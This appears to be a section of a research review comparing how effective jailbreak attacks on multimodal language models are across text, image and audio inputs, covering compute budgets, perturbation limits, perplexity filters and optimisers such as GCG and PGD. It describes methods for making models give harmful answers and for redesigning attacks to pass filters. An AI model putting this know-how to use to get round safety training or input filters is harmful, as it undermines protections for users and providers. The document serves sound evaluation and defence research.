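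The case for FLOPs is that they measure the computation behind each call to the target model, while a count of calls treats them all as equal. One answer might follow a simple rewording and another might follow hours of search. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs put both on the same scale, regardless of the hardware or how efficient the code is. Researchers can also convert FLOPs to energy, processor hours or money for a particular machine.

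Whether to budget by target calls or by computing depends on the attacker's access. When the target is a commercial service, the provider runs the model, so a FLOPs total includes work the attacker doesn't do. Target calls are the better main budget there, with the attacker's own computing reported separately. When the attacker runs an open model on their own machine, nobody limits the number of calls, so the constraint is computing.

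Measuring effort in FLOPs can also make a model look safer merely because it is larger. For JailBroken, the compute to 50% risk rose from 8.2 TFLOPs on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 22.8 on the 7-billion version. The ASR after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%, but the larger model took more compute to run. Similarly, a channel can look safer because its inputs fill more tokens, so each try takes more compute.

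### How many text tries equal one image try?

Both papers tested only text, where inputs are usually short. An image can use far more tokens than the sentence it replaces. In the invented example below, each try on an 8-billion-parameter model includes 50 tokens of typed text and a 300-token answer. The image tries also include a picture, and the audio tries a recording.

| Type of try | Added tokens | Total tokens | Computing (TFLOPs) | Text tries for the same computing |
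|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 350 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Text and 13 seconds of speech | 83 | 433 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Text and a compact image | 256 | 606 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| Text and a detailed image | 900 | 1,250 | 20.0 | 3.6 |

The token counts follow Gemma 3 for the compact image, Qwen3.8 for a detailed image of 960×960 pixels, and Qwen3.5-Omni for the speech. So the number of tokens an image uses depends heavily on the model that receives it, and there is no general rate for converting image tries into text tries.

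The table leaves out the encoder. An image encoder with 400 million parameters would add about 2.9 TFLOPs to process the detailed picture's 3,600 patches, raising the last figure from 3.6 to about 4.1. The table does count input tokens, whereas the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues give for simple template attacks counts the target model's compute only for the tokens in its answer. That shortcut is tolerable for short text prompts, but here it would make a try with a detailed image appear to take the same compute as a text try.

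A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose each detailed-image try succeeds 10% of the time on every request and each text try 5%, and that tries are independent. With ten calls each, the image attack succeeds on 65% of requests and the text attack on 40%. But ten image tries use 200 TFLOPs, enough for 35 text tries, which would succeed on 83% of requests. The image attack is therefore stronger when the attacker's calls are limited but weaker when their computing is.

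Comparing tries by their price can give a third result. If a provider charged five times as much per output token as per input token, the detailed-image try would cost about 1.6 times as much as the text try, not 3.6 times. The answers are equally long, so a higher output price makes the difference in input a smaller share of the total cost.

### Work done before the first try

Many attacks need preparation, and image and audio attacks often need more of it than text attacks. A simple way to include it is to write the cost per request as:

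cost = F/n + r + K·v

F is one-off work, such as designing a template or collecting a library of pictures, that is shared across n requests. r is the preparation for each request, K is the number of tries, and v is the cost of each try. If every try needs a new picture or recording, v includes the cost of making it.

Rewriting a request often takes more compute than any other preparation. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 500 tokens to rewrite a request uses 8 TFLOPs, more than a whole text try in the example above. One rewrite and one detailed-image try together use 28 TFLOPs, as much as five text tries. But if the attacker makes ten image tries with the same rewritten request, the rewrite adds only 4% to the compute those tries use.

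Writing words onto a picture takes ordinary drawing software and almost no computing. Generating a picture with a neural network can take much more, while generating speech probably takes little by comparison. A hypothetical speech generator with 1 billion parameters, producing 25 tokens per second, would use about 0.7 TFLOPs to make a 13-second recording, roughly a tenth of the computing used by the audio attempt itself.

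Human effort is harder to count, and He and colleagues say that their method omits the work of designing templates. This omission probably favours text, since later attackers can copy its many existing jailbreaks without repeating that work. Leaving the effort out is still reasonable when comparing how weak each channel is against someone who starts today.

### Reporting costs that don't match

Researchers can't always equalise everything, but they can show readers which comparisons are fair. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, provide a good model. They study jailbreaks that make an image slightly unlike the examples a model saw in training. For each of ten methods they list the starting input, the interaction with the target, the extra resources and the method's role in the comparison. Five of the ten are enough to show the idea:

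| Method | Interaction with the target | Extra resources | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | One call, no feedback | A fixed layout for writing text in an image | Closest matched baseline |
| JOCR, the paper's own attack | One call, no feedback | One call to rewrite the request, then varied rendering | Proposed method |
| CS-DJ | One final call | An image database and several rounds of retrieval | Baseline with more resources |
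| MIRAGE | Several calls in one conversation | A language model and generated images | Not matched on calls |
| SI-attack | Several shuffled candidates | Random rearrangement of an image | Used only to study how such attacks work |

On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 requests, JOCR succeeded 74.5% of the time, CS-DJ 61.0% and FigStep 24.5%. Only JOCR and FigStep are matched on target calls and starting input. JOCR's lead over CS-DJ is still informative, because CS-DJ's extra resources should have helped it. On GPT-4o, with a different list of requests, CS-DJ led JOCR by 37.5% to 31.7%, but its extra resources might explain that result.

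The match with FigStep is also imperfect. Zhou and colleagues treat JOCR's rewriting call as preparation, which is correct when counting only calls to the target model. But better wording could itself raise the attack success rate, so a stricter test would give FigStep the same rewritten requests.

Attackers also spend effort on tuning. To check that they had not handicapped CS-DJ, the researchers tried it at five strengths and found that its default was best. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, CS-DJ's ASR at the default strength was 56.8% in that check but 48.9% in the paper's main comparison, where JOCR also scored 56.8%. If the higher figure for CS-DJ is correct, JOCR had no lead on that model and list of requests.

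The paper's only entry that uses text alone is the plain request with no jailbreak, which succeeded 2.5% of the time on GPT-4.1. So the table shows how to report costs, but it doesn't compare the best attacks through each channel. That comparison would need rows for strong text and audio attacks, and columns for the channel, the attacker's access and the number of tokens per try.

### A shared benchmark can still leave budgets unequal

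Researchers often try to compare attacks fairly by running many of them on one benchmark. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 attacks that involve images, 15 defences and a single set of requests. It applies the same success rule to every attack. The answer must score at least 3 out of 10 for harm, 3 out of 5 for matching the request and 3 out of 5 for detail.

This removes several of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare. The shared code also helps, because small programming differences can have large effects. In *AdversariaLLM*'s tests, correcting the token handling raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights and requests.

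Jia and colleagues set no common limit on target calls or computing, so each attack searches in its own way. The best white-box attack reached a 62.9% success rate on MiniGPT-4, an older open model, while the black-box attacks ran on other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the white-box attack's success came from its access and how much from the weakness of MiniGPT-4.

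Attack success in this benchmark depends heavily on the target model. MML, a black-box attack that hides the request across text and an image, succeeded 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o but only 0.3% on DeepSeek-VL2. The benchmark has no audio or text-only attacks, so it can help compare image attacks with one another but can't show whether images are a weaker channel than text.

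## Can limits on perceptible change be made equal for words, pixels and sound?

Two attackers with the same access and budget can still differ in how far they may change the input. Many image and audio attacks work under a perturbation limit, a cap on the size of the change, usually meant to keep the change hard to notice. Text attackers often have no such limit. The reason, according to *AdversariaLLM*, is that text has no natural counterpart to a slightly altered pixel and realistic attackers control almost everything they type.

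### Four common limits

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. Under a limit of ±8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8. A digital recording is also a list of numbers, called samples, which give the height of the sound wave thousands of times per second. Researchers often scale samples to run from −1 to 1 and cap the change to each one. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early work on fooling speech recognition, uses this kind of limit, taken from image research, and notes that it might not be a perfect measure of distortion.

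For text, some researchers cap the share of words the attacker may replace. Others cap perplexity, which measures how unusual a sequence of words is according to a language model.

| Limit | Typical value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change per pixel | 8 steps out of 255 | The pattern that the changes form |
| Maximum change per audio sample | 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 | How loud the recording is |
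| Share of words replaced | 10% | What the new words mean |
| Perplexity | Low enough that 99.9% of normal text passes | Whether fluent text openly asks for something harmful |

These limits allow changes of about 3% of a pixel's range, 1% of the maximum audio amplitude and 10% of the words. The percentages measure different things, and none directly measures what people notice, so the higher figure for text doesn't necessarily mean that its limit is the most generous.

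### Why equal numbers are not equally noticeable

Under the same audio limit, a change can be faint in one recording and obvious in another. Engineers compare the loudness of a change with that of the original in decibels, as 20·log₁₀(largest change ÷ largest sample). With a limit of 0.01, the change can reach −34 decibels in a recording that peaks at 0.5, but −14 decibels in a quiet one that peaks at 0.05.

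Limits also differ widely between papers. *WaveGuard* (2021), which tests defences for speech recognition, mentions earlier attacks with limits of 100 and 400 on the 16-bit audio scale, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. It describes a limit of 500 as fairly perceptible. On a scale from −1 to 1, these three limits are about 0.003, 0.012 and 0.015.

Even relative loudness is a poor guide to how noticeable a change is, because one sound can hide another that is close to it in pitch or time, an effect called masking. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of music clips for how similar they sounded. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original with that of the change, had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, where 1 would mean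 the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The best existing measure reached 0.35. The pairs included changes of pitch and speed as well as added noise, which probably made the signal-to-noise ratio look worse than it would for noise alone.

Pixel limits have similar problems. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but can change many pixels by a lot. Conversely, a small numerical change can sometimes alter what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's perception of small image changes with a family of pixel distances, including the maximum change per pixel, and found that none matched that perception. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used such distances, and half of those did so because other papers had.

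The share of words replaced can be just as misleading. Replacing "now" with "not" in "The doctor says that you can now take this medicine" changes only 10% of the words but reverses the advice.

### Counting the attacker's options

One way to compare limits on text, images and audio on a single scale is to count the inputs each limit allows. A choice among 2ⁿ inputs carries n bits, so the attacker's nominal freedom in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that count.

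A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. At ±8/255, each can take up to 17 values, from 8 below the original to 8 above it. Specifying one of the possible altered images therefore takes up to 150,528 × log₂17, or about 615,000 bits. Specifying twenty tokens added to a text request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, takes 20 × log₂32,000, or about 300 bits.

| What the attacker may change | Options | Nominal freedom |
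|---|---|---|
| A 224×224 colour image, ±8/255 | 17 for each of 150,528 numbers | 615,000 bits |
| Four seconds of 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second, ±0.01 | 655 for each of 64,000 samples | 599,000 bits |
| 20 added tokens | 32,000 for each token | 300 bits |
| One word of a ten-word sentence | 10 positions, 32,000 words | 18 bits |

By this count, the image attacker has about 2,000 times as much freedom as the text attacker who adds 20 tokens. But the ratio greatly overstates the difference in usable control, because an attacker who already has enough freedom gains little from more. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites an attack on image classifiers that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen numbers out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

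The count also changes little with the limit. Doubling the image limit to ±16/255 raises nominal freedom by only 23%, and removing the limit about doubles it, even though the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

Which changes the attacker can make also matters. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricts the attacker to a set number of randomly chosen directions of change, then measures success for each combination of that number and the perturbation limit. The paper notes that well-chosen directions probably work better than random ones, so two attackers with the same number of bits can have unequal control.

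*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) comes closer to measuring how much control each input bit gives an attacker. Fort tried to force small language models to produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens, either by replacing input tokens or by changing the vectors that input tokens are converted into. Image and audio content enters a multimodal model at roughly this second point. On Pythia-70M, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, but could control about 24 output tokens by changing the vector of a single input token.

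Per bit of input, however, the token attack is stronger. Each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while a token from this model's vocabulary carries about 16 bits. The attacker needed to control about 8 bits of input per bit of output when replacing tokens, and about 22 when changing vectors. The vector attack was about 200 times as strong but had more than 500 times as many nominal bits. Fort suspects that the model doesn't fully use all 16 bits in each number. If it effectively used only six, the two attacks would be about equally strong per bit.

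These figures can't be used to equate limits across input types for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to produce a useful harmful answer rather than an exact string of random tokens, and an image attacker can reach the vectors only through the encoder. They are still decent evidence that continuous inputs give an attacker more control than tokens do, though the advantage is smaller than a count of bits suggests.

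### Three audio limits on one model

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested whether a looser limit makes an audio jailbreak stronger. Its attack, WhisperInject, needs white-box access. It alters a recording of a harmless phrase, such as a question about the weather, so that the model gives a harmful answer to a request that is never spoken. The researchers tried three limits on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model from Alibaba, with 23 requests. They also calculated STOI (short-time objective intelligibility), which estimates how easy speech is to understand. Higher scores mean clearer speech.

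| Limit per sample | ASR | ASR under a second judge | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.0% | 91.3% | 0.696 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 82.6% | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 91.3% | 0.591 |

Any recording that meets the limit of 0.2 also meets the limit of 0.3, so loosening the limit can't weaken the best possible attack. The dip in success at 0.3 must come either from the search missing attacks that exist or from chance, which is plausible because the difference is only five requests. Over this range, the speech became steadily harder to understand, with no measurable gain in the attack's success.

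Even 0.2 is a very loose limit, about 13 times the level that *WaveGuard* describes as fairly perceptible. WhisperInject is designed only to keep the words recognisable, and the distortion may be noticeable. Five listeners who did not know the phrases in advance identified the words in all 66 clips, although hearing the same two phrases repeatedly may have helped them.

The test also shows that usable control can differ under the same limit. Compressing the altered recordings as MP3 files cut the ASR on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 87.0% to 26.1%, but left it unchanged at 69.6% on Phi-4-Multimodal.

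### How conventions can decide a ranking

*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on systems that match text, images and audio, for example to find a picture that fits a caption. The attacker alters an input so that the system matches it with the wrong thing. The tasks are retrieval and classification, where no model has to refuse anything, so the results are not evidence about jailbreaks. But they show what can happen when each channel has its own usual limit on changes.

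| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10% of tokens | 0.01 |
| Dataset | MSCOCO | XmediaNet |
| Classification, older attack | 26.0% | 100% |
| Classification, new attack | 37.3% | 100% |
| Retrieval, older attack | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval, new attack | 24.3% | 65.3% |

The paper attributes the low text scores to words being discrete and the high audio scores to the signal being continuous. That may be right, but the limits alone could produce a large gap. Limiting changes to 10% of the words allows one replacement in a ten-word caption, worth about 18 bits. A limit of 0.01 on each sample allows about 150,000 bits in one second of audio. If the usual limits had been 30% of the words and 0.001 per audio sample, the gap might have been much smaller, or text might have scored higher than audio.

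The datasets also differ. Zhang and colleagues' new attack on images, used with the ImageBind model, succeeded in 95.4% of retrieval tests on XmediaNet but 71.3% on MSCOCO. A difference of that size would account for more than half of audio's 41-point lead in retrieval. With the older attack, text had a higher success rate than audio in retrieval, so the ranking depended on the attack even under fixed limits.

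### A limit designed for text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a text limit that needs no original sentence for comparison. It depends on how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in ordinary writing, and works like this:

1. Count how often each pair of tokens appears in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text.
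2. Estimate the probability of each token given the one before it, by dividing the count for the pair by the count for the first token. Adding one to every pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.
3. For each run of eight tokens, take the seven probabilities P₁ to P₇ and calculate the perplexity, (1 / (P₁ × P₂ × … × P₇))^(1/7).
4. Reject the input if the perplexity of any run reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text stays below.

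Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a bizarre pair one in a billion. A run with one bizarre pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes, but with two, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the input fails.

Earlier filters calculated perplexity with a large language model, often the one under attack. Perplexity then depends on the model used, so the same limit isn't comparable across models. Pair counts give one standard for all models, and a researcher can see which pairs caused a rejection.

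The researchers tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 requests. The filter stopped nearly all attacks by GCG and by PRS, which combines a fixed template with a random search for added text. But when the researchers redesigned the attacks to stay under the limit, PRS averaged an ASR of 82%, compared with 89% without the limit. GCG fell from 28% to 24%, and PAIR, which already writes fluent text, stayed at 13%. Filtering only the original attacks would have made PAIR look stronger than PRS under this limit, when it was actually weaker. Limits on images and audio should likewise give a fair comparison only if the attackers can adapt to them.

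The redesigned PRS chose from the 100,000 most common pairs. Twenty tokens made only of such pairs have at most 166 bits of nominal freedom, compared with about 300 for freely chosen tokens, so a large loss of options need not make the attacker much less successful.

The choice of threshold matters more. On Llama 2 7B, PRS achieved 63% under the standard limit, but reached only about 25% in a smaller test of 50 requests with a stricter threshold that let through 95% of natural text. The limit also affects languages unequally. It rejected 0.3% of the plain requests in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish, mainly because the counts come from text that is meant to be English.

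Perplexity is useful for comparing text attacks with one another, but it measures how ordinary the wording is, not whether a person would notice an attack. A fluent story that openly asks for instructions for a crime would pass a perplexity limit, so no perplexity value corresponds to a limit of ±8/255 on pixel changes in an image.

### When does an attacker need stealth?

A user who attacks their own chat session doesn't need to disguise the attack, so they can upload an image of pure noise or a recording that sounds like static. But if someone plays a sound near another person's voice assistant, the owner may hear it and intervene.

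| Situation | Who or what might notice | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| A user attacks their own session | Nobody | None |
| The service screens its inputs | An automatic filter | Whatever that filter rejects |
| A stranger's picture reaches someone else's assistant | A person glancing at it | What people notice without seeing the original |
| A sound plays near someone else's assistant | Anyone in the room | What people notice at that volume and distance |

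Most text jailbreaks belong in the first two rows. When an image paper limits its changes to ±8/255, that limit often comes from the third row, so comparing its attack with an unlimited text attack understates what an image attacker can do in their own session.

*The Great Contradiction Showdown* (2024) uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to argue that there is a trade-off between jailbreak success and stealth in models that read images. Roughly, the less the text and image reveal about the answer the attacker wants, the more often the model must fail to give that answer. Requiring stealth from an attacker who doesn't need it could therefore make a channel look safer than it is.

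### Three ways to match the channels

Researchers could set each limit so that people detect the changes equally often. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did something close to this for images in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They asked people to judge seven kinds of change, such as recolouring and small distortions of shape, at several strengths each, and used the results to place all seven on one scale of noticeability. To extend this to words and sound, researchers could give people an original and an altered version and ask which one was altered. They could then find the limit in each channel at which people are right, say, 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and compare attack success rates at those limits.

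Researchers have to measure how often people detect a change, since they can't rely on a label such as "imperceptible". In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), 6% of listeners heard noise in clean recordings and 83% heard it in the attacks that the paper calls imperceptible. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated the originals as clean 82% of the time, and attacks shaped to human hearing 36% of the time. Listeners in the second study were more likely to suspect clean audio, so the two studies' raw detection rates aren't comparable. Asking people to pick the altered version from a pair largely avoids this problem.

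Limits can be set so that people notice changes equally often in text, images and audio. This suits attacks on other people's assistants, but it works badly for text. Readers would spot a string of random tokens almost every time, while a smooth rewording might pass as an original sentence even though they can read what it says. Detection rates also depend on whether people can compare the input with the original, which a real victim usually can't.

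Another approach is to require that the altered input keep its meaning for people. Listeners would have to transcribe the same sentence as before, viewers give the same description, and readers give the same paraphrase. WhisperInject's listening test is a version of this. But people can understand badly distorted speech, so an attacker can pass the test with a change that everybody notices. And if every clip scores 100%, the test can't show how close the attacker is to the limit.

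For text, the researcher also has to decide whether an attack must preserve the meaning of a harmful request or, as in WhisperInject, that of a harmless sentence. Nearly every jailbreak meets the first requirement, because it still has to convey what the attacker wants, but most text jailbreaks fail the second. A comparison that applied the first requirement to text and the second to audio would give the text attacker a much easier task.

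The remaining option is to set no limit and report how noticeable each attack is. This suits users who attack their own sessions, so it is the best default for comparing jailbreaks. Readers who care about hidden attacks can then see which results might apply to them, but they can't assume that an obvious attack would fail if it had to be subtle. PRS seemed ineffective under the perplexity filter until the researchers redesigned it, and an image attack that covers the picture in visible noise may not need all of that noise. Researchers who also want to assess hidden attacks should rerun each attack with a limit based on what people notice, and let the attacker adapt to that limit.

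## With full access to the model, do optimised images beat optimised text?

When researchers have optimised text and non-text inputs against the same model, text has often done as well or better, even though white-box attackers can compute gradients, which should give images and audio their clearest advantage. The idea that optimised images are by far the easier route comes partly from 2023, when researchers had a good optimiser for images but poor ones for text.

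### Why words are harder to optimise than pixels

An optimiser needs a score that can improve a little at a time, and "harmful or not" is all or nothing. Attackers therefore usually aim for something easier to measure, the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. A model that starts this way tends to carry on and answer. If x is the input and y is the opening the attacker wants, the aim is to make this loss as small as possible:

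L(x) = −log Pr(y | x)

The standard method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers L, then resets any value past the perturbation limit to that limit. Audio attackers do the same with the samples of a recording.

Text needs a more roundabout method. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. At each step it replaces one token in the string it adds to the request, called the suffix:

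1. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower L.
2. The attacker shortlists the most promising replacements at every position in the suffix.
3. The model runs on a random sample of these candidates, which gives the true L for each.
4. The candidate with the lowest L becomes the new suffix.

GCG has to test candidates because a gradient reliably predicts the effect of small changes only, and swapping a word is a large change. Suppose the loss is (x − 0.3)². At x = 0 the loss is 0.09 and the gradient is −0.6, so increasing x should help. If x is a pixel value, it can move to 0.1, where the gradient predicts a loss of 0.03 and the true loss is 0.04. But if x can only be 0 or 1, like a choice between two words, the gradient predicts a loss of −0.51 at x = 1, while the true loss is 0.49. The swap raises the loss more than fivefold, and the attacker has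 to test it to find that out.

### What the weak text optimisers of 2023 hid

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks a month before GCG appeared. They gave two text optimisers older than GCG up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. On Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such output, the better optimiser succeeded 8% of the time. PGD on images succeeded 100% of the time on every multimodal model they tried. These included MiniGPT-4, which contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the image attacks always worked on the same language model that had resisted most of the text attacks.

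Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text optimisers were too weak, so they tested them on GPT-2, a small model. They first searched by brute force until they found inputs that produced a particular rare token, then set the optimisers to find any input that did the same. The better optimiser, ARCA, succeeded in 11.1% of cases, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens to work with. If an optimiser misses most of the attacks known to exist, its failure is poor evidence that a model is safe. They conjectured that a stronger optimiser might break text-only models too.

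GCG soon confirmed this. It got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Llama 2 7B Chat with 56.

The jump from 8% to 99% reflects an easier task as well as a better optimiser. Carlini and colleagues wanted a particular phrase, while Zou and colleagues accepted any answer that attempted the harmful task. AutoPrompt, an optimiser from 2020, reached 95% on the same 100 requests, but only 25% when the target was an exact harmful string. GCG reached 88% on the exact strings. The easier task did little for GBDA, a poor optimiser that both papers tested on Vicuna, which scored at most 1% in the first paper and 4% in the second.

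AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same method, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tests replacements there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions. When Zou and colleagues gave both the same number of candidates per step, one AutoPrompt suffix worked on 35% of new requests to Llama 2 and one GCG suffix on 84%. A researcher who had tried only AutoPrompt would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was to text attacks.

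A high score from one optimiser is therefore good evidence that a channel is weak, but a low score may only mean that the optimiser is weak. The 2023 finding about images was sound, but the gap between images and text was mostly due to differences between the optimisers. Other researchers sometimes attribute it to the channels themselves. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a September 2023 survey, cites Carlini and colleagues for the view that multimodal models have weaker defences, and attributes this to the large number of dimensions in visual input.

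Image optimisers can also miss better attacks. *Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested several image attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two older attacks with optimised images succeeded on 38% and 43% of requests, while FigStep, which uses a typographic image and no gradients, succeeded on 72%. An attacker with full access can use typographic images too, so the scores for optimised images understate how vulnerable the image channel is.

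Geng and colleagues adjust an image until its vectors resemble those of the words in the request. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, these images succeeded 74% of the time with no accompanying text, compared with 3% for the plain typed request. But the typed request had no optimised suffix, so the result is weak evidence about whether the best image attack beats the best text attack.

### Equal steps are not equal computing

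Researchers often give each optimiser the same number of steps, which is unfair because steps can differ in how much computing they take. With 128 candidates per step, as in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a GCG step takes about as much computing as 131 forward passes, each over roughly 100 tokens of request and suffix.

A PGD step needs only one forward pass and the gradient, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes. But each pass also processes the image, so with 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, it covers 1,100 tokens. Multiplying the number of passes by the tokens per pass gives a rough estimate of the compute used.

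| One step of | Passes | Tokens per pass | Passes × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with 512 candidates | 515 | 100 | 51,500 |
| GCG with 128 candidates | 131 | 100 | 13,100 |
| GCG with 32 candidates | 35 | 100 | 3,500 |
| PGD on an image of 1,000 tokens | 3 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| PGD on an image of 576 tokens | 3 | 676 | 2,028 |
| PGD on a recording of 200 tokens | 3 | 300 | 900 |

The version with 512 candidates is the original one from Zou and colleagues, and 576 tokens is what LLaVA-1.5 uses for an image.

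By this measure, 500 steps of GCG with 128 candidates use about as much computing as 2,000 steps of PGD on the larger image. With the original 512 candidates, they use about as much as 7,800 PGD steps. Text therefore gets more computing than images when both run for the same number of steps, which could explain a win for text but not a win for images.

But extra steps help only if the attack is still improving. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against 30 open models one at a time, and every attack worked in fewer than 500 steps. Safety training made little difference to how long the attacks took. On models like these, an image attacker would gain little from another 1,500 steps.

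### Optimising both channels on the same model

In *JailBound*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared optimised text and images on three open models they had full access to. They first trained simple classifiers on each model's internal states to find the boundary between inputs the model treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe. Then they altered the text, the image or both to push harmful inputs across that boundary.

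| ASR | Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Optimised text | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Optimised image | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Both, optimised separately | 88.3% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Both, optimised together | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

Text beat images by 11 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 8 on MiniGPT-4, and lost by less than 2 on Llama-3.2-Vision. The text optimiser was probably a poor one. At each step, it calculates where the gradient would move each suffix token's vector, then picks the nearest real token without testing any alternatives. In 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, PEZ, a method built on a similar idea, scored 11% on Vicuna, while GCG scored 99%. Using GCG might therefore have increased text's lead.

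On the other hand, Song and colleagues let the image attack change each pixel value by at most ±8/255, while the text attack could add any 20 tokens. The image attack might have done better without that limit. Every input in the text attack also kept its original picture, which already showed unsafe content, so the attack wasn't purely text.

The judge is a bigger problem, because it counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Requests with no attack already succeeded 31% to 73% of the time, partly because the benchmark includes topics such as financial and health advice, on which a model may answer reasonably. An irrelevant answer to a garbled suffix would also count as a success. The list also includes ordinary words such as "however" and "public", so a harmful answer containing one would count as a refusal. The table is decent evidence that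 images had no general advantage here, but the exact gaps aren't reliable.

Optimising text and image together beat optimising either one alone on all three models. This suggests that image input adds risk even on Qwen2.5-VL, where optimising the image alone worked less well than optimising the text alone. But the joint attacker could change two inputs instead of one and used more computing per step. A text-only attacker with the same computing and a better optimiser might have closed some of the 25-point gap between text alone and both together.

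*On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) makes a similar comparison for audio, using four open speech models. The harmful request was typed text in every attack. The text attack used GCG to add a suffix to the request, the audio attack used PGD to alter an accompanying recording of speech or music, and a joint attack did both. The researchers optimised each attack on eight requests and tested it on 480 others.

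The audio attack was consistently less successful than the text attack. A 16-token suffix alone succeeded 90.9% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but even a 64-token suffix worked only 3.0% of the time on Google's Gemma 3N. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens small changes to the sound before they reach the language model.

The perturbation limit could explain the result just as well. The audio attacker could change each sample by at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 200 times tighter than the strictest limit tested with WhisperInject. The text attacker could choose any tokens except the special ones that control a model's formatting.

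The text attack may also have had more computing. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, and GCG, the text attack, tested 32 candidates per step. If a recording takes up 200 tokens, the text attack used about four times as much computing as the audio attack. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the text search stopped improving after a few hundred steps while the audio search kept improving slowly, so an equal computing budget would probably have narrowed the gap. However, Krishnan and colleagues tested fewer candidates than the original GCG, which tests 512, so the text attack wasn't at full strength either.

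The joint attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as the attacks through one channel, with the largest ratios in cases where neither attack worked well alone. The researchers say in an appendix that the joint attack at first gave little or no improvement. They assumed that text was dominating audio on Qwen2-Audio, so they shortened the suffix until the two were more even, and combining them then helped. Audio therefore seems to help most when the text attack is short or the model resists it, as Gemma 3N does.

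The joint attack also has to run every candidate suffix together with the recording. With the same 200-token recording, that takes about three times as much computing as text alone. Krishnan and colleagues found a version that was four to six times faster, which optimises the suffix without any audio and then optimises the recording with the suffix fixed. Its success rate was about 10 points lower on average, but with long suffixes and recordings the two versions performed about equally, and sometimes the faster one did better. The joint search could in principle have found the same attacks, so it was clearly missing some.

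### Images that work on one model only

Someone attacking a closed service with optimised inputs usually has to rely on transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimised images almost never transfer. They tested more than 40 open models, and each image worked on the model it was built for but had little or no effect on the others. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on models outside the group. Transfer was no better between models that shared an image encoder or a language model.

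The only exceptions found were among near-copies. When two models had the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image built on one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. An image built against eight close relatives of a target did nearly as well on the target as a direct attack, but few attackers would have that many close relatives of a commercial model.

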